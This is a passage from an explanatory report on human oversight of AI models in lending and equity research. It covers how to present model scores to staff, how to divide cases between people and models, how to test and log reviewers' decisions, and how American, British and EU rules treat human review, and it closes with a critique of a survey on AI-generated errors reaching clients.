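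People can make better decisions with less information. Suppose the AI gives a borrower a 55 per cent chance of repaying, while the specialist's own reading of the application suggests 35 per cent. She averages the two estimates, gets 45 per cent and refuses the loan. But the AI has already used everything she read, so the best estimate is still 55 per cent and she should approve. If the screen shows only "above 50", she has to assume a typical score in that range, say 80. She then gets an average of 57.5 per cent and approves the loan.

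The same vagueness can also cause a wrong refusal. If the AI's score is 95 and her own estimate is 15, seeing the full score brings her to 55 per cent and she correctly approves the loan, while seeing "above 50" brings her to 47.5 per cent and she refuses it. The simple signal helps only if borrowers like the first outnumber borrowers like the second, as they evidently did. A threshold of 70 would not help the first borrower, because the screen would show "below 70".

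In this experiment the specialists had no information that the model lacked. The AI alone would have been right 82 per cent of the time, so departing from it was on average a mistake, and the signal worked by reducing underreliance. The researchers planted no errors, but a signal that makes officers follow a good model more closely will presumably make them follow a faulty one more closely too.

The 50 per cent threshold was right only because both kinds of mistake were equally serious. A bank that earns £3,000 on a good loan and loses £60,000 on a bad one should set the threshold at about a 95 per cent chance of repayment. It should also let officers look up the full probability, because a "yes" alone doesn't show whether the borrower only just passed. When offered a choice, 69 specialists chose the full probability, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI at all.

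Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such advantage for simple signals. In their experiments, members of the public judged whether factual statements were true. A signal with three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the full probability. These participants could search the web, which the AI could not, so they often had their own information to combine with its estimate. Simplifying a score is easy, but a bank should test it on its own officers before assuming it will help.

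### Ranges and warnings about unusual cases

A single number such as $2.10 can make an analyst more confident than she should be. If the model's typical error is 10 cents and its errors are normally distributed, the screen could show a range of $1.90 to $2.30, which should contain actual earnings about 19 times in 20. The firm can check this by counting how often actual earnings fell inside past ranges. The pump analyst's forecast of $2.40 is outside the range, so either she has information that the model doesn't use or she has made a mistake, and it is worth spending half an hour to find out which.

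Probabilities should also be checked against outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues sorted their AI's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. A bank can do this with old loans. If 6 per cent of borrowers with a predicted default rate of 3 per cent went on to default, the bank should show analysts 6 per cent when the model predicts 3 per cent.

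Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI gave an answer with certainty than when it gave a probability of 50 per cent. This saves effort if the certainty is justified. But GPT-4 Turbo's confidence scores stayed high while its forecasts got worse. Scores like these draw attention away from the forecasts that need checking, and a firm would do better to show no score than to display them.

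Warnings are meant to draw a busy person's attention to the files that most need checking. The traffic-light ratings given to doctors using ChatGPT did this with some success, but they relied on comparing several models' answers. Flagging companies whose figures are unlike those the model learned from takes less computing. However, if a model has 70 unrelated inputs and the firm flags any file with an input outside the range of 99 per cent of the training data, it will flag about half of all files (1 − 0.99⁷⁰), and analysts would soon ignore the warnings. It is better to measure how unusual each file is as a whole and flag only the most unusual few per cent.

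The wording of warnings matters too. Ben-David and colleagues (2025) studied an app that predicts when customers are about to overdraw their bank accounts. *Introduction to the Special Issue* reports that many customers ignored its warnings, even though acting on them would have saved money, and that simpler messages got more responses. "Debt figure predates the March acquisition: check" is more useful to an analyst than "low model confidence". The main risk of such warnings is that she treats every file without one as safe, replacing errors of commission with errors of omission.

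### Dividing cases between people and models

If officers can't check every case, a firm can let the model decide some and leave the rest to them. Agarwal and colleagues used the decisions of 1,501 people who saw the AI's probability for every statement to estimate how well different arrangements would work.

| Arrangement | Predicted share correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
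| People with the AI's probability in every case | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever its probability that a statement was true was below 33 or above 69 per cent. A second experiment tested every arrangement except the AI working alone, and the results were within 1.6 points of the predictions. When the AI was confident, people who overruled it usually made things worse. When it gave a probability of 50 per cent, and so would have been right only half the time, people were right 62 per cent of the time. The AI's advice on uncertain cases added almost nothing, so a firm could withhold it and keep its staff's estimates independent.

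The drawback is that nobody looks for errors in the confident cases. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong in one of every 20 answers to which it assigns a 95 per cent probability, and a data fault can make it confidently wrong far more often.

Evidence from car loans suggests that difficult cases should not always go to people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2 per cent more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8 per cent fewer defaults. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come mainly from the riskier or more complex ones.

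A bank would do better to ask whether the officer knows something the model doesn't. The public could search the web, and the suppliers who benefited from a slider knew customers on whom the model had little data. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists did better on average when given background information that the AI lacked, but not when given its predictions. Kesavan and colleagues (2025) found that letting staff at an American car-parts retailer adjust the forecasts behind its stock orders raised profits by 4.92 per cent on average, with larger gains for products with little sales history. If an officer has no interview or soft information to draw on, even a complex loan may be better left to the model.

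Another option is for the officer and the model to decide independently, with a second officer reviewing only the files on which they disagree. In the earlier example, the model is right in 90 per cent of cases and the officer in 85 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 78 per cent of files and are right on nearly all of those. If the second officer is also right 85 per cent of the time, the bank gets about 95 per cent of decisions right, with 22 files in every 100 needing a second review. But the disputed files are probably harder than average, and the second officer must be right on more than about 61 per cent of them for the bank to do better than it would with the model alone.

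Sorting cases also lets a bank limit workloads. Forty full checks of 20 minutes each would take more than 13 hours, so an officer with forty files is bound to skip most of them. If the bank chooses 15 files for a full check, she can do those in five hours and give the rest a quick look. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less to profits when they were mentally tired, which is another reason for a daily limit. But a bank that halves the number of files per officer needs twice as many officers.

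### Testing the reviewers

These measures don't show whether a particular officer catches errors. A firm can test this by giving her a practice set of old files with planted faults. The set should also include plenty of files where the model is right, and the firm should record how often she accepts the model's forecast for each kind, because someone who rejects everything will catch every fault.

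If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, her catch rate is 60 per cent, but luck would typically move that figure by about 11 percentage points, so one such test isn't enough to rank officers. Practice sets also have to contain a higher share of faults than real work does. If one file in 50 had a fault, a realistic set with 20 faults would need 1,000 files. But people who expect faults look harder for them. There is little published evidence on how well this kind of practice works in finance, though quick feedback helped people override an AI's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

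Feedback can also correct overconfidence in one's own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI too little weight almost entirely because they overrated their own information. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. More proof of the AI's accuracy would not help such people much, but seeing their own scores might. In an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), the share of managers who handed hiring decisions to an algorithm rose from 34 to 50 per cent once they saw how well they had done.

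The firm needs a log of real decisions. AEA RCT Registry's *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* describes a bank trial, planned to run from September 2025 to September 2026, that records the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final action. An analyst's log should also include her reason and, later, the outcome. The firm can then calculate the value of an override by subtracting the published forecast's error from the model's error. The companies in the table are invented.

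| Company | Her first estimate | Model | Published | Reason | Actual | Value of override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | $2.40 | $2.10 | $2.16 | Factory visit | $2.20 | +6 cents |
| Valve maker | $1.50 | $1.62 | $1.55 | Managers sounded cautious | $1.64 | −7 cents |
| Crane maker | $3.10 | $2.90 | $2.90 | None | $3.08 | 0 |

The analyst did not override the model on the crane maker, so a list of overrides would omit that forecast, but her first estimate was 16 cents closer to the actual result than the forecast she published. A series of such entries would be evidence of overreliance. After a year or two, she can also compare her reasons for disagreeing with the model, and may find that her factory visits improve forecasts while her impressions of managers' tone do not. If 26 of 40 overrides beat the model, the margin over an even split is nearly twice what luck would typically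 produce, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

A lender that logs its forecasts and their outcomes still can't record whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) showed in a theoretical model that people who see only some outcomes may never find out whether a machine is better than they are.

### One analyst's week

Suppose the pump analyst has six forecasts to publish in a week. On Monday she records her own estimate and a reason for each before she opens the model. For three of them, her estimate and the model's differ by less than 10 cents and there is no warning, so she lets a formula combine the two. She still picks one of the three at random for a full check, since the two estimates may be close only because they share the same error.

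The analyst does a full check on the other three companies. A warning on the first leads her to discover that the model's debt figure omits an acquisition, so she reports the fault and publishes her own estimate. On the second, she finds that she has counted a large contract twice in her spreadsheet, and she adopts the model's number. For the third, the pump maker, the list of inputs confirms that the model includes the inventories but not the production line. She calls a customer and then publishes an estimate of $2.16.

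The times below are assumptions, but a firm could easily measure its own.

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Recording six estimates and reasons, 5 minutes each | 30 |
| Combining two forecasts by formula, 5 minutes each | 10 |
| Four full checks, 40 minutes each | 160 |
| Practice set with planted faults, one hour a month | 15 |
| Entering outcomes in the log | 20 |
| Total | 235 |

That is just under four hours, or about 8 per cent of a 50-hour week. Full checks of all six forecasts would take another 70 minutes. In a busier week she could put off the practice set and the log without losing much. But she still has to record her own estimates before she sees the model's $2.10, because any forecast she makes afterwards won't be independent of it.

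## Rules for firms that rely on models

The pump analyst's weekly routine is voluntary. Regulators tell banks in some detail how to build, test and monitor a model, but say much less about the person who reads its output. Where they expect a human reviewer, they mostly describe the training and powers she should have. None of the main American, British or European rules requires a firm to measure how often she catches an error.

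### A model's life inside a bank

American banks used supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when three federal agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main steps, which are easiest to follow for a single model, such as one that predicts defaults on small-business loans.

The developers first write down what the model is for. They test it on data they did not use to build it, and the lending staff can question its assumptions. The bank records the model in an inventory of all models in use or under development. A useful entry would give the model's owner, approved use, known weaknesses and next review date.

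How closely the bank examines the model depends on the model's purpose and how much money is at stake. In the earlier lending example, the bank loses 60 per cent of the amount lent when a borrower defaults. If a model understates the default rate by one percentage point, losses exceed the forecast by £6 million on a £1 billion portfolio, but by only £60,000 on a £10 million one. The Federal Reserve accepts much lighter controls for models that matter little, as long as the bank notices if they start to matter more.

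Before the bank first uses the model, validators normally examine its design and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. They might ask why the developers left out late payments to suppliers, or whether a five-ratio formula like Altman's does as well. If the business needs the model sooner, the bank may start using it before validation is complete, but it should warn users and either restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. If a vendor refuses to share its code or data, the bank should still validate the product, and it can always compare the vendor's forecasts with results.

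Even an accurate model is risky when used for loans unlike those it was fitted to. Suppose the developers fitted it to loans of up to £250,000 for firms with three years of accounts, and a branch manager starts using it for new restaurants. The model will still produce a percentage for them, so the software should restrict it to the kinds of loans it was fitted to.

Once the model is in use, the bank regularly compares its errors with thresholds. In the earlier example of 60 expected defaults among 1,000 loans, a threshold of 75 would raise a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time. The bank should set the threshold in advance, because people who earn bonuses on the loans can explain away almost any bad year afterwards. When refitting no longer helps, the bank retires the model. The bank then needs to know which other models used the retired model's output.

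The Federal Reserve calls scrutiny of a model at every stage "effective challenge". The challengers need the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to get the model changed. Standing is probably the hardest to arrange, since the head of lending can launch a model even after a junior validator finds a serious fault in it.

### Generative AI and the gap in the American guidance

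The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if a bank's poor control of its models is unsafe or breaks the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. Suppose the pump analyst's brokerage belongs to a large American bank. The guidance covers the vendor's boosted-tree forecast. It doesn't cover her spreadsheet if that contains only simple arithmetic, or a chatbot that reads the pump maker's filings and proposes $2.10. It seems to cover only part of a system such as GPT-InvestAR, in which a language model scores annual reports and a regression then ranks the stocks.

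The agencies let each bank choose its own controls for the excluded tools. In its 2026 bulletin *Model Risk Management*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative AI and agents. It calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. Examiners are to focus on the damage a failure could do, so a simple program that can start payments may count as riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no requirements for banks. It distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone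 uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in.

Under this framework, a bank may consider the degree of human oversight when it classifies a system's risk. That is reasonable if the reviewer stops errors. But if she approves forty files a day without reading them, the bank could give the system a lower risk rating even though it gets almost no real oversight.

Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has had its own principles for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. The steps are much the same as in the American guidance, with a named senior executive responsible for them. But the British definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a language model's written credit assessment could count as a model under the PRA's principles and still fall outside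 the American guidance.

### Which financial uses are high-risk in Europe

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and its list of stand-alone high-risk uses is exhaustive. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explains how the list applies to lenders and insurers.

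| Intended use of the AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person who applies for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Assessing a company's creditworthiness from its accounts | No |
| Deciding on margin credit, which clients borrow against their securities | No |
| Detecting fraud in credit applications | No |
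| Valuing collateral | No |
| Monitoring borrowers for internal risk control after the bank has lent | No |
| Forecasting a listed company's earnings | Not on the list, so probably no |

The Commission says that having a human reviewer does not change a system's classification. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, as a personal credit score nearly always does. The Commission's rule on reviewers seems better than the OCC's, because a firm can easily add a reviewer in name only.

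The restaurant owner is a borderline case. If he has set up a company, a system that assesses the company's credit is not high-risk, even when the bank also checks him as the loan's backer. If he is a sole trader, the Commission treats him as a natural person, but it does not count a system as high-risk if it scores him using only business data. Adding his personal bank statements would probably make the system high-risk. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

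The pump analyst's forecasting model does not appear to be high-risk, because her forecast concerns a company and the Commission does not regard buying shares as an essential service. An AI system that her employer used to monitor and evaluate her performance would be high-risk, because the Act lists such systems under employment. According to William Fry, another law firm, a broad-purpose system with one high-risk function is high-risk as a whole. A bank can therefore make a harmless tool high-risk by adding such a function, and a general office assistant that a vendor also offers for scoring mortgage applicants would be high-risk too.

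The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so firms now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

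The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which matter because a firm that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covers quality management. A bank that buys a scoring system therefore has no official standard for organising human oversight.

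### What the reviewer has to do

| Rule | What it requires of the reviewer | Evidence about the review |
|---|---|---|
| American model risk guidance | Nothing specific for staff who use a model's output | None required |
| OCC framework | Nothing binding | None required |
| PRA principles | Justify adjustments to a model's results | Independent review of those adjustments |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Have the competence, training and authority to oversee the system | No set measure of errors caught |
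| GDPR, Article 22 | Have a real influence on decisions about people | No set measure, but the firm must be able to show compliance |
| American broker rules | Supervise staff and the research they publish | Tests of supervisory procedures, with no set measure of errors caught |

The Federal Reserve recommends comparing outcomes with expert judgement where a model's design depends on that judgement. This would test an expert's assumption about house prices in a default model, but not a credit officer's decision to accept the model's estimate.

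Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of this bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since in Skitka's experiment training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which they miss problems the system didn't flag. The Act's general duty to test risk controls arguably extends to the reviewer, but Article 14 itself does not require a bank to plant errors or count how many the reviewer finds.

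Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. The law allows exceptions, for example when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Britain's version, rewritten in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, also depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved.

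Under the GDPR, unlike the AI Act, a human reviewer changes the legal position, because Article 22 does not apply if the reviewer genuinely makes the decision. Banks therefore have a reason to name a reviewer on every file. European data protection authorities have warned that token review is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore has a weak defence if its officer always follows the score. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case.

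American brokers and investment advisers work mostly under general rules. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, reminded its members in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker must supervise its staff, test its supervisory procedures and have a reasonable basis for the recommendations and price targets in its research. An adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty and must review each year whether its compliance procedures are adequate and effective. These reviews come closest to requiring evidence, but a firm could probably pass one by showing that someone had signed off on every report. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology.

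The pump analyst also has to certify that her report reflects her personal views. Her certification is probably false if she publishes $2.10 while privately expecting $2.40, but it is true if she believes the model's forecast without having checked anything. The requirement therefore gives investors some protection against insincere research, but very little against overreliance.

A loan officer's signature on a file is weak evidence that the officer caught the model's errors. If officers sign all 10,000 of a lender's files, the lender has 10,000 signatures whether the officers caught 160 of the model's 200 serious errors or only 20.

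Some controls may encourage people to defer to the model, as approval rules probably did among the suppliers that Costello and colleagues studied. An officer who has to justify every departure from the model, but never has to justify agreeing with it, has one more reason to agree. In addition to the override logs and planted-error tests described earlier, a firm could require written reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

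### Do AI errors reach clients?

Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports a survey that seems to show how often reviews fail. Macabacus, a New York company that sells productivity software to finance teams, sponsored the survey. In the results, published on 10 September 2026, 62 per cent of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The article's title overstates this finding, since the respondents were people rather than firms and some of the errors may have reached only internal decision-makers.

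Macabacus surveyed its 75,000 users and analysed conversations with hundreds of clients and prospects. Randall does not report how many users replied. People who have had trouble with AI may have been more likely to answer, and Macabacus, a software company that recommends more guardrails, has an interest in a worrying result.

Nobody counted the errors. Of the 62 per cent, 46 per cent (about 29 per cent of all respondents) answered "probably, but no one noticed", so they were guessing about mistakes that, as far as they knew, nobody had seen. The 38 per cent who were confident that no error had got through could also be wrong, because they would not have known about an error that nobody noticed.

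Even if all these beliefs were correct, the survey would be a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose each respondent knows of 100 AI-assisted documents a year, and 1 per cent of them go out with an error. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With ten documents and an error rate of 10 per cent, it is 65 per cent. The survey results would be nearly the same in both cases, although the difference would matter a great deal to a client.

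The answers about working habits are probably more reliable, because people know their own habits first-hand. Among those who used AI daily or weekly, 36 per cent worked at firms with no guardrails. About 85 per cent of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client, though this doesn't show how many errors they found. AI had made 43 per cent of analysts and associates more confident in their work, compared with 29 per cent of their seniors. Randall suggests that this gap makes errors more likely to go unnoticed, but a senior reviewer who distrusts the output may well check it more carefully.

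A firm could measure how many of the AI's serious errors its reviewers catch by keeping the AI's drafts. It could pick 200 delivered documents at random and pay someone outside the team to trace the figures in both the draft and the final version back to their sources. If 40 drafts contained a serious error and 10 of those errors remained in the final versions, the reviewers caught 75 per cent. Chance would typically move that figure by about 7 percentage points, and the outside checker will have missed some errors too.
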